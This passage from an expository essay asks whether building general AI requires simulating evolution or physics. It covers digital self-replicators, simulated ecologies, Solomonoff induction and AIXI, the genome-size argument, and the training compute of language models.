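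A follow-up by some of the same researchers undercuts this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had developed a test that recognises a single self-copier, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. They counted how many programs each method went through before the first one appeared:

| Method | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| Letting programs interact | 5,000,000 |
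| Drawing every byte at random | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful byte made more common | 94,000 |

A well-chosen random search therefore found a self-copier after testing about a fiftieth as many programs as interaction did. Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, since a self-copier can spread only by overwriting other programs, but interaction isn't an unusually powerful way to find one. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search, which fits this result.

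The programming language mattered far more. In a version of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. They also arose in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor, where more capable kinds repeatedly replaced earlier ones. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions, even though self-copiers are possible there and often spread when the researchers planted one.

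SUBLEQ's self-copiers are probably too long to arise by chance. The shortest that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If all 25 bytes have to be right, a random string will be correct about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. So self-copying arose easily in one simulated world and was very unlikely to arise in another, although both languages can express any computation. The successful languages also have convenient instructions for moving data. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the evolving programs in *Computational Life* cannot change the interpreter, the software that carries out each instruction.

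### Bigger worlds and better senses

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute simulated a grid of cells containing land, water and food. Each creature, or agent, is a piece of code controlled by an artificial neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers. The agents have no memory, learn nothing during their lives, and have no goal beyond surviving and reproducing. Their networks change only through mutation, when a parent copies its network into a child.

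One experiment simulated a beach. Agents that wandered inland without a sense of direction usually failed to find the water again and died, leaving the nutrients in their bodies on land. This gradually moved most of the nutrients out of the sea, and the population starved, although any agent that could walk inland, eat and return would have had plenty of food.

Trips inland to forage evolved in 17 of 20 runs when the agents had a compass, but in only one of 20 when they didn't. With a compass, the trips evolved in all four runs at each of the three largest world sizes, from 256 × 256 to 1,024 × 1,024 cells, in three of four at 128 × 128, and in two of four at 64 × 64.

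The researchers did 192 more runs in worlds of two sizes, 128 × 128 and 512 × 512. Populations in the smaller worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the larger ones. Foraging trips evolved in the larger worlds at about six times the rate in the smaller ones. With a compass, these trips evolved at about 35 times the rate without one, though the data are compatible with anything from 14 to 89 times.

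Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world does better only because it is like many small worlds side by side. They divided the same total area and the same number of starting agents into different numbers of worlds. Foraging trips emerged in all four 512 × 512 worlds, and no population died out. They also emerged in fifteen of the sixteen 256 × 256 worlds. In the sixty-four 128 × 128 worlds, foraging was unreliable and many populations died out. The starting population hardly mattered, because the food supply soon brought each world to a similar number of agents. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, explains in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that early bad luck is less likely to wipe out a large population, so useful behaviour has more time to become established.

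Sight also helped. In the largest ocean world, agents that could see a 7 × 7 patch around them reached an average population of about 63,000, compared with 23,000 for blind ones. They moved less, ate more, and killed about three other agents for every four attacks. Seeing a 3 × 3 patch was hardly better than blindness, and widening the view from 7 × 7 to 9 × 9 added almost nothing. The researchers suggest that agents without memory have little use for distant information.

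The largest runs took 10 to 14 hours on one graphics processor. At two operations per network parameter, the agents' neural networks used roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per run, about 25 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate for evolution.

### Why the novelty runs out

Evolution is open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of creature without limit. Life on Earth has done something like this for billions of years, but no artificial world clearly has. Gregor and Besse write that the process in Tierra "eventually peters out". Russell Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's creatures and found no growth. In 1997 Mark Bedau and colleagues studied a similar program and concluded that such systems lack the statistical signs of open-ended evolution. The one they studied, though, had no parasites and little interaction between creatures.

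The Avida experiment on EQU was bound to run out of new functions to reward, because it offered only nine rewards. The lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced eventually collected all nine, after which its descendants had no new function to gain from. The Kempner worlds have no such list, but their agents can do only a few things. In a typical run on a 256 × 256 beach, the agents had cleared the land by step 200,000, and the population then stayed largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million steps.

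Tierra is harder to explain, and researchers disagree about what is missing. One possibility is computing power. Tierra's memory had room for only 750 ancestors, which is tiny compared with natural populations. Bejjani and colleagues found that larger worlds do more than average out the luck of smaller ones, but their larger worlds mainly made a few behaviours more reliable rather than producing a steady stream of new ones. The obvious test is to make a world enormously larger without changing its rules. The Kempner group has taken a step towards this by spreading its worlds over several processors.

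If novelty still ran out, the rules would probably be the cause. Ray thought a language's tolerance of errors was crucial, and quoted the researchers Farmer and Belin, who called this probably the central problem in the study of artificial life. The contrast between Forth and SUBLEQ supports their view of how the first self-copier arises. It is weaker evidence about what happens later, because self-copiers are common in Forth and nobody has seen anything like a brain evolve there.

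Gregor and Besse think most artificial worlds also lack some general principles. In their view, each new kind of creature should create opportunities for others, as plants do for grazers and grazers do for predators. Creatures should have no built-in limit on size or complexity. The programmer should neither decide in advance what counts as an individual nor supply an operation for reproducing one.

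Some evidence supports the first principle. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, another study that used digital organisms, identifies coevolution, in which creatures adapt to one another, as a source of complexity. But coevolution can't be the whole answer, because Tierra's creatures coevolved with parasites and hyper-parasites and novelty still ran out.

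### Having a program invent the world

If a good world needs a long series of suitable challenges, a programmer may never manage to write them all. The computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed automating the job. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls for an "AI-generating algorithm", a program that starts from something simple and produces general AI by learning as much as possible for itself. It has three parts:

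1. a search for the architecture of the AI, meaning how its neural network is laid out
2. a search for the algorithm by which it learns
3. a process that generates the environments in which it learns

Clune considered the third part the hardest and the least studied. He and his colleagues had begun work on it with a program called POET, which generates obstacle courses and agents that try to cross them. According to Gregor and Besse, the program keeps a collection of environments, each paired with an agent, and adds a new pair only if it differs enough from the others. An agent that solves one environment can then help identify new ones that are neither trivial nor impossible.

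The evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't guarantee that an AI-generating algorithm would work, though Clune cites it to argue that his approach is the only one certain to succeed. Evolution had a real planet and what he calls "unfathomable amounts of computation". An AI-generating algorithm would have to replace the planet with something far simpler, and nobody has shown that this would work.

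Clune recognised that finding the right abstraction was an open question. He bet that one exists, and that leaving out most of the natural environment's processes would reduce the computation by enough orders of magnitude for computers to run the search in the coming years. On balance he expected this approach to reach general AI before the usual one of designing and combining parts by hand, though he was very unsure. His approach is a compromise between simulating evolution and the algorithm view, because it keeps evolution's way of searching but leaves out its physics.

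Gregor and Besse, then at DeepMind, took up his proposal and asked what physics such a world should have. Evolution took billions of years to build brains out of atoms, so they propose building a world from much larger pieces, each containing a small neural network. The pieces exchange signals and energy under simple rules, and a piece with enough energy can rewrite its neighbour's network. Any group of pieces that keeps itself going or spreads would count as a creature.

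They argue that such a world could contain general intelligence. The activity of a brain, they suggest, is roughly a rule that updates each neuron and each connection using local information:

(hₜ, Wₜ) = F(hₜ₋₁, Wₜ₋₁, xₜ, v)

Here h is the state of the neurons, W the strength of their connections, x the input, and v fixed properties such as which neurons connect. The rule F may be fairly simple. If each piece of the world can carry out such a rule, enough pieces can in principle form something as capable as a brain.

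That argument shows what could exist in the world, but not what would evolve there. SUBLEQ can also contain self-copying programs. Gregor and Besse call their work a blueprint. They built a simplified version on a grid of up to 400 × 400 pieces and said that scaling it up would need further advances. Their design also starts with neurons, which had to evolve on Earth. If neurons were one of the hard steps, as their single origin on Earth might suggest, supplying them would remove a large part of the search.

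### How coarse the world could be

None of these worlds resembles nature closely. Tierra has no geography beyond positions in memory, and Avida has no chemistry. Water in the Kempner worlds flows downhill, but an agent turns 90 degrees at a time and eats by choosing an action called "eat". Parasites, logic functions and foraging trips still evolved in them. So natural selection doesn't need molecules to produce complicated adaptations, and anyone who says it needs them to produce intelligence has to explain why intelligence is different.

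But nothing that evolved in these worlds is nearly as intelligent as a crow. This is weak evidence against coarse worlds, because the experiments used so little computing. The Kempner agents could not have become very clever in any world, however detailed, because they had no memory. Walsman says his group does not know whether a virtual octopus would need "the scale of the entire world" or only a small, well-designed environment.

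The experiments suggest which features of a simulated world are worth including. EQU evolved only when there were intermediate rewards. Whether self-copying could begin depended on the programming language. A compass and more space made foraging trips far more likely. None of these improvements required simulating physics in finer detail, and the rewards and the compass took almost no computation. These results make Shulman and Bostrom's guess that a purpose-built environment would work better than a copy of nature seem more plausible.

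It is hard to know what kind of world to build. Lenski and colleagues could reward the steps towards EQU because they knew in advance what those steps were. Nobody has a similar list for general intelligence, and in nature the steps arose without anyone having to know them. A program that invents environments might find them, but the total computation would include all the environments that led nowhere. Finding the coarsest world that could produce intelligence may therefore take a great deal of computation, even if running it takes very little.

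## The view that a discovered algorithm would be enough

On the algorithm view, once somebody finds the right procedure for intelligence, a computer can run it, much as a calculator can add without simulating an abacus. Nobody has to find a world in which intelligence would evolve.

The most precise version of this idea is in the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which gives a formula for an agent that he believes is the most intelligent possible. The formula builds on a way of measuring how simple something is.

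### The shortest program

A one-line program can print the digits 01 half a million times. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits x, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, p is a program for it, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits.

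The answer depends on the programming language, but only by a limited amount. A program written for one language will run in another if an interpreter comes first, and the interpreter adds the same number of bits whatever the program is. For long strings this fixed amount hardly matters.

No program can compute K for every string. Finding a short program that prints x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length. To show that no shorter one exists, you would have to know what every shorter program eventually prints, and the halting problem rules out a general method for that.

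### Continuing 010101

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this notion of simplicity into a rule for prediction. Suppose that you feed a universal computer coin flips instead of a program. The chance that the flips happen to spell out a particular program p is 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves it. The chance that the output begins with x is therefore

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

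To predict the next digit, you keep the programs that have matched the data so far and separately add up the weights of those that print a 0 next and those that print a 1.

A real programming language has too many programs to check by hand, so this example uses a toy language. Each program has two parts. The first gives the length n of a pattern, written as n − 1 ones followed by a zero. The second is the pattern itself, which the computer prints over and over. The program 1001, for example, prints 010101… forever, because 10 means "two digits" and 01 is the pattern. It has 4 bits, so its weight is 2⁻⁴, or 1/16.

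These are all the programs in the toy language whose output begins with 010101:

| Repeated pattern | Program | Length in bits | Weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1001 | 4 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 0101 | 11100101 | 8 | 1/256 | 0 |
| 010101 | 111110010101 | 12 | 1/4,096 | 0 |
| Any longer pattern starting 0101010 | various | 14 or more | 1/8,192 in total | 0 |
| Any longer pattern starting 0101011 | various | 14 or more | 1/8,192 in total | 1 |

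The weights add up to 274/4,096, and only half of 1/4,096 belongs to programs that print a 1 next. The rule therefore gives a probability of 547/548, or 99.8 per cent, that a 0 comes next. The shortest program supplies 93 per cent of the total weight, so using the rule is nearly the same as trusting the simplest explanation.

The rule eliminates programs whose output doesn't match the digits seen so far. Before any digits arrive, it gives 0 and 1 equal chances, and a program that prints only zeros has four times the weight of 1001. The second digit rules out the all-zeros program. The probability that the next digit is 0 is 75 per cent after 01, 97 per cent after 0101 and 99.8 per cent after 010101.

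With a universal language in place of the toy one, the rule works for any sequence that a program can generate. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derives a limit on its errors. If ξₜ is the probability that the rule gives to the correct digit at step t, then over an endless sequence

Σ (1 − ξₜ)² ≤ ½ ln 2 × K

where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. If that program has 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 347. Each time the rule gives the correct digit less than an even chance, it adds more than a quarter to the sum, so this can happen at most 1,386 times, however long the sequence continues.

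The rule is incomputable, because some programs in a universal language run forever without printing another digit, and no general method can identify all of them. When there is little data, its predictions also depend on the choice of language. Someone could invent a language in which the shortest program matching the data prints 0101011, and the rule would then predict a 1. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, says that theorists often treat the choice of language as irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice.

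### From prediction to action

Prediction alone doesn't make an agent, because an agent also has to choose what to do. Hutter's agent, called AIXI, acts in steps. At step k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. Its life ends at step m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the formula for its next action in one line. With what each operation ranges over in brackets, it is

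aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum includes every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each q is a program for a possible world. The computer U runs it with the agent's actions as input, and it outputs what the agent would observe and the rewards it would get.
- The last sum includes only worlds that match everything that has happened so far, along with one possible future. Each has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so shorter programs count for more.
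- The square brackets hold the total reward in that future.
- Each Σ to the left of the brackets averages over what the world might do at one step, and each max assumes that the agent then takes the best available action.
- "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest value, which is the one AIXI takes.

The last sum extends Solomonoff's distribution to include actions, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains.

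Suppose AIXI has one step left and can press one of two buttons. Only two programs match its experience. In a 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In a 12-bit program, the right button gives a reward of 3 and the left gives nothing. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left button is worth 4 × 1 = 4 and the right is worth 1 × 3 = 3. AIXI presses the left button. If the right button gave a reward of 5, AIXI would press it instead.

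According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more reward on average over all computable worlds, weighted by simplicity. Another agent may do better in a particular world, for instance because its designer knew about that world. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, under which AIXI ranks highest by definition. An obvious objection is that people live in one world and have little reason to care about the average over all of them.

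AIXI is also incomputable. A program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

### The simulations inside the formula

AIXI is the best-known mathematical ideal of a pure algorithm for intelligence. Its one-line definition doesn't mention physics, but evaluating it would take far more simulation than anyone who wants to rerun evolution has proposed. The last sum in the formula includes programs for every computable world. If the physics of the real world is computable, one of these programs simulates the whole universe, including the agent's surroundings and everyone in them. Others simulate universes with different laws. A computer evaluating the formula would have to run all of these programs for every sequence of actions the agent could take.

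This does not establish the necessity claim, because AIXI defines the best possible agent, and a system can be intelligent without being the best possible or computing its answers in the same way. The toy rule continued 010101 by relying almost entirely on a 4-bit program that does not describe the physics of whatever produced the digits.

AIXI runs exact simulations of universes because its formula ignores how long a program takes. A short program that needs Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations to simulate the history of the universe has the same weight as a program of equal length that finishes in a second. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" (2002) gives slow programs less weight, and Genewein and colleagues mention it as a way to make the theory computable. An agent with limited computing power would have a similar reason to prefer fast, coarse models, such as a driver's rough idea of where a ball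 will roll.

AIXI also cannot consider a world containing another AIXI agent because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, AIXI is incomputable and such a world is therefore not in its sum. The paper widens the set of worlds so that such agents can reason about one another.

### What a time limit costs

Hutter designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and lets each run for at most t steps before every action. It works like this:

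1. Before the agent starts, the computer checks every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs that have a proof that they never overestimate the reward they will earn.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. Before each action, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

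If any program within these limits acts as intelligently as a person and can justify its estimates with a short enough proof, AIXItl will do at least as well by this measure. The computing it needs before each action is of the order of

t × 2^l

and checking the proofs at the start takes much longer still.

For programs of up to 400 bits, or 50 bytes, 2^l is about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, so a single action would take more computing than Lloyd thought the universe could have done in its whole history. The 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimated for rerunning evolution would be enough for one action if the programs had at most 17 bytes and each ran for only one operation. Trying every program is therefore a far less practical route to AI than simulating evolution.

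Hutter wrote that he had reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". This is an achievement as a definition, but those questions already contained nearly all the difficulty of building AI. The algorithm view requires a procedure that can run on an actual computer.

Researchers have built rougher approximations. The most successful one that Hutter described in 2012, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors and samples possible futures instead of checking them all. It learned noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a version of *Pac-Man* by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter thought it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games this way, and that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might do it. In 2015 DeepMind reported that one algorithm had learned 49 Atari games, training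 separately on each, but that algorithm used a neural network and did not come from AIXI.

Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, since knowing thermodynamics is not immediately enough to build a modern engine. But they see a link to current practice, because training a large network to predict text can count as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's rule, and planning can be added. They say the arguments for this link are neither complete nor conclusive.

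### Evolution's notes

In his 2000 paper, Hutter raised what he called a serious problem for his own approach. Evolution had enormous computing power, and human genes may store results from it that guide people's reasoning. If so, a short algorithm might take far too long to work those results out again. A programmer could copy them from the genome or the brain, but then the important part of intelligence would be in the copied information rather than the short definition.

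Hutter illustrated this with a number called Ω, the probability that a computer fed with coin flips will eventually halt. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to determine whether each of about 2ⁿ programs halts, but the time needed to compute them grows faster than any computable function of n. He suggested that evolution could have coded something like Ω into our genes.

Taken literally, this is implausible. If physics is computable, evolution was a computation, and no computation of its size could have worked out more than a few digits of Ω. But the worry does not depend on Ω, because ordinary facts, such as the combination of a safe, can also be short to write down but take a long search to find. Natural selection tested a vast number of designs, and genes record what survived. An algorithm that lacks this information may have to repeat much of the search. If so, the evolution anchor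 would be relevant to the algorithm view too.

### Under a gigabyte

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could have stored in it. Human DNA is about 3 billion letters long, and each letter is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to record. The total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain.

The genome is far too small to hold a wiring diagram of the brain. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one of roughly 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so just listing where each connection goes would take some 460 terabytes, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. DNA must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, and the brain must acquire most of its detailed structure from growth, chance and experience. Supporters of the algorithm view conclude that the inborn part of human intelligence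 is small enough for people to find and write down as a program.

Deutsch makes a stronger version of this argument in his 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School published in abridged form. He argues that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the information needed for it must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. There are about 35 million single-letter differences, and a compact list of them would take roughly 40 megabytes. Most of them probably have nothing to do with thinking.

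But a small software update can add a major feature only if the computer already has the program it modifies. Likewise, the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees modify an animal that can already see, remember, learn and plan. Some of these differences may also work by making the brain larger, in which case much of the algorithm could already be present in apes. Deutsch denies this, but the DNA comparison does not show that he is right.

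A more general objection is that the genome does nothing on its own. A cell reads it, chemistry folds the proteins it describes, a womb supports the embryo, and years of experience shape the brain. Counting only the DNA may be like measuring a program without counting the computer that runs it. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, 750 megabytes is an upper limit on the information needed to specify an inborn design *given* a cell to read the genome and a world for the organism to develop in.

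The cell probably adds little information specific to human intelligence. Its basic machinery is similar in all animals, and the genome contains the instructions for building most of it. In 2001 a cow gave birth to a gaur, a wild Asian ox, after biologists put the nucleus of a gaur cell into a cow's egg. The egg's machinery could therefore use another species' genome.

Chemistry is a bigger difficulty. The laws of chemistry take few bits to write down, so adding them hardly lengthens the description. But a computer that used them to run a genome would have to simulate an embryo molecule by molecule, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating even an adult brain alone at that level of detail would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. If physics is computable, the genome argument shows that a fairly short program for an inborn human brain exists, but that program is a physical simulation. It is reasonable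 to hope that a short and *fast* program also exists, but the size of the genome does not establish it.

A person gets much more information from the world than from the genome. By common estimates, the eyes send the brain about ten million bits a second. Over thirty years that comes to about 10¹⁶ bits, more than a million times what the genome holds. A learning algorithm would need some substitute for this experience, but not necessarily a simulation, since a computer can learn from cameras and recordings of the real world.

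An animal inherits more than a good learning rule. Hutter notes that a robot that started with no knowledge could let its battery go flat before it learned to recharge it. Animals have reflexes, and parents often protect their young. An AI in a data centre has engineers to keep its power on, so it can probably do without many of the instincts that take up space in the genome.

### Running the brain's algorithm directly

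If the brain runs a compact learning algorithm, finding it could save a lot of computing. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "Lifetime Anchor"* (2021), the researcher Steven Byrnes works out what would follow if human intelligence came from a learning algorithm that is quite unlike today's neural networks, that people could understand, and that nobody has found yet. He says he does not fully believe these assumptions.

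If engineers discovered the algorithm, they could run it directly, without simulating the neurons that carry it out. Byrnes compares this to multiplying numbers directly on a laptop, which takes nanoseconds, instead of using the laptop to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them.

He also gives an example from biology. Some animals have small loops of neurons that produce a steady rhythm. A loop of 30 neurons might do no more than generate a wave, which a programmer can write in one line:

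y = sin(ωt + φ)

ω sets the speed of the rhythm and φ sets where it starts. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, simulating the 30 neurons takes 30,000 FLOP/s for a simple model and 36 million for an electrically realistic one. Calculating the sine a hundred times a second takes about 2,000 FLOP/s.

Byrnes expects that engineers who understood the algorithm could eventually train it with much less than the 10²⁴ FLOP that Carlsmith's estimate implies for thirty years of a brain's work. He also expects that it would get most of the experience it needed from videos, books and virtual environments, followed by comparatively little practice in the real world.

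All this depends on his assumptions. The sine wave is a favourable example because the loop's purpose is obvious and the mathematics is old. Nobody knows how much of the brain would simplify in the same way. Some circuits may already be close to the shortest description of what they do, so engineers would save little by rewriting them.

### One idea or many details

Deutsch thinks the missing discovery is philosophical. He argues that computers are universal, so they are already the right kind of machine. People create new explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described, but nobody understands how they do it well enough to write a program that does it. Deutsch considers it plausible that "just a single idea" is missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

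Deutsch dismisses the picture of AI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, and compares it to curing infections by balancing the body's humours. AIXI is close to a pure example of what he rejects, although it resembles Popper's account in discarding guesses about the world that the evidence refutes. AIXI starts with every possible guess, which makes it incomputable, whereas a person has to come up with a few good ones. The idea Deutsch thinks is missing is an explanation of how people do that.

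Deutsch also claimed in 2012, before language models, that AI had made no progress towards general intelligence in sixty years. His argument that a single idea was missing relied heavily on that apparent failure.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on birds and planes, argues that the discovery may not need to be profound. His main point is that the brain would look complicated whether or not intelligence required it. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain would work just as well, evolution would have favoured intricate brains, because the larger brain would burn far more energy and hardly fit through the birth canal. A longer childhood would provide more experience, but also more chances to die before reproducing. The complexity of brains is therefore almost no evidence that AI has to be complex.

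Kokotajlo adds that more computing makes the missing design easier to find, though he does not claim that enlarging a bad design will make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. But with engines that strong, many crude designs would fly, so inventors would need less insight to find one.

He said that a critic who shows that AI needs some feature of the brain must also show that engineers will not work it out soon after they have enough computing power. He sketched one such argument: people learn from much less data than neural networks do, jobs such as running a company offer little data to learn from, and decades of research had not closed the gap. He thought this was a good argument but was not yet convinced, since somebody in 1895 could have said much the same about the energy efficiency of birds.

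The forum post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* draws a different lesson from flight. The Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, tested simple models of lift in wind tunnels and built gliders based on the results. The post argues that a plane is more like a bird than a blimp, and that AI will likewise resemble the brain. This counts against the idea that AI researchers can ignore brains, but it doesn't support the claim that simulation is necessary, because the Wrights took a few principles from birds without copying details such as feathers.

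Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from rewards), doubts that human insight into thinking matters most to progress in AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more computing power eventually win by a large margin. In chess, programs that searched deeply through possible moves beat those built around human understanding of the game. Something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton wrote that two methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving with more computing power. He advised researchers to build in only the means of discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

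Sutton's examples are impressive, but they come from areas where a program can easily tell whether it has succeeded, such as winning a chess game or transcribing speech correctly. His lesson is also hard to reconcile with a sharp contrast between algorithms and simulated evolution, because evolution is itself a general search method that used a great deal of computing. Someone who took his advice to the extreme might build something much like Clune's AI-generating algorithm.

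These authors agree that nobody has to simulate the physical world to get AI, but they disagree about what is missing:

| Author | What is missing | What more computing would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter | An efficient approximation to a known formula | Everything in principle, but at an impossible cost |
| Deutsch | An understanding of how people create explanations | Nothing by itself |
| Byrnes, on his assumptions | The brain's own learning algorithm | Little until somebody finds the algorithm |
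| Kokotajlo | Possibly little besides size and training | It would make a working design easier to find |
| Sutton | General methods that can use more computing | Most of the progress |

Evidence for one of these views can therefore count against another. If Deutsch is right, Sutton's examples are not steps towards general intelligence, and if Sutton is right, it is a mistake to wait for a brilliant idea about creativity.

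### Learning rules that machines find

A computer may be able to make the discovery. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a computer had found a new rule for reinforcement learning, which determines how an agent changes in response to experience. Researchers had almost always designed such rules by hand.

Oh and colleagues used a neural network as the rule. The network took in an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and put out targets for changing the agent's behaviour and predictions. Many agents, each playing a game, learned under this rule at the same time. The computer then adjusted the rule in the direction that would have earned the agents more reward, and repeated the process. The researchers left open what some of the predictions should be about, so the search could find useful quantities to predict.

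The main search used 57 Atari games, the kind of test Hutter had hoped for in 2012. The rule it produced scored higher on them than any existing rule. It also did better than several leading hand-designed methods on other sets of games not used in the search, which suggests that it had not merely adapted to Atari.

This result supports the algorithm view in one respect, because the search found a learning procedure that works beyond the worlds it arose in. It also somewhat supports Sutton, because computation did what people used to do by insight. It fits less well with Byrnes's assumption that people will be able to understand the algorithm, because this one is a network of numbers.

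The search did need simulated worlds, though Atari games are extremely coarse, with no chemistry and hardly any physics. But the search started with a lot that people had already designed, including neural networks, a method for training them and the idea of learning from rewards. Evolution had to find its equivalents of all these. The experiment shows that a computer can improve one part of a learning system by searching in worlds that take little computing power to simulate, which is a much smaller task than finding a whole algorithm for general intelligence.

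## What systems trained on data show

Language models are the closest thing yet to a test of whether intelligence requires simulating the physical world. They are neural networks that learn to predict text, and companies build chatbots and coding assistants on them. Developers don't simulate a planet or a brain to make one, so if intelligence required such a simulation, language models should fall well short of intelligence.

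### How a language model learns

Developers start with an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random at first. A computer then repeats four steps:

1. It gives the network a passage of text.
2. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
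3. The computer looks up the token that really came next and calculates the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token.
4. It works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly different, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

Suppose the passage is "She filled the kettle and waited for it to", and the network gives "boil" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. If the fourth step raises the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39. Once the network has learned spelling and grammar, it has to learn other things to lower the loss further. For example, a network that can multiply will be better at continuing "17 × 23 =".

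Researchers call this stage pre-training. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, lists two further stages, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the network trains in much the same way on example answers from people. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at a task, such as a maths problem with a known answer. A program checks each attempt, and the computer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

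None of this simulates physics or evolution. No population of networks competes to reproduce. The fourth step calculates which way to move every weight at once, whereas evolution makes random changes and keeps whatever survives. Some reinforcement learning takes place in artificial environments, such as a copy of a website, but these environments are ordinary software.

### Fifty seconds of evolution

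Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a language model from xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies seldom publish such figures, so outsiders estimate them, sometimes from little evidence. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative". Newer models may well have used more than Grok 4, since the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

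The table sets Grok 4 beside the totals from earlier sections.

| Computation | FLOP | Compared with training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain does in thirty years, from Carlsmith's estimate | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Simulating a brain's spiking neurons for thirty years | 10²⁷ | 2 times |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history, by Cotra's count | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times |
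| The history of the universe, by Lloyd's estimate | 10¹²⁰ | 2 × 10⁹³ times |

By Cotra's count, the computing that trained Grok 4 would run about fifty seconds of evolution.

Models trained at roughly this scale can solve hard mathematical problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and scored high enough for a gold medal, though both failed to solve the same problem. The organizers had also chosen problems that a talented teenager could solve in a few hours.

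Language models can also predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to do this, which beat leading general-purpose models in its developers' own tests.

An agent's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on the next. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models in Pieces* that a task on the web often depends on a single step, such as logging in or picking the right version of a product. An agent that handles every other step can still fail the whole task by getting that one wrong.

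Language models have not refuted the necessity claim, because people still dispute whether any system counts as human-level AI. But they have narrowed it by writing original proofs, which once looked like a fair example of what only an evolved mind could do. Anyone who still holds the claim now has to name an ability that these systems lack and explain why only a simulation could supply it.

### What the text brings with it

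The best reply appeals to the origin of the training data. People wrote the text, and people are the product of four billion years of physics and evolution. On this view, the universe has already done the computing and a language model learns from the result, so fifty seconds' worth of extra computing is enough only because training builds on what evolution and human culture had already produced.

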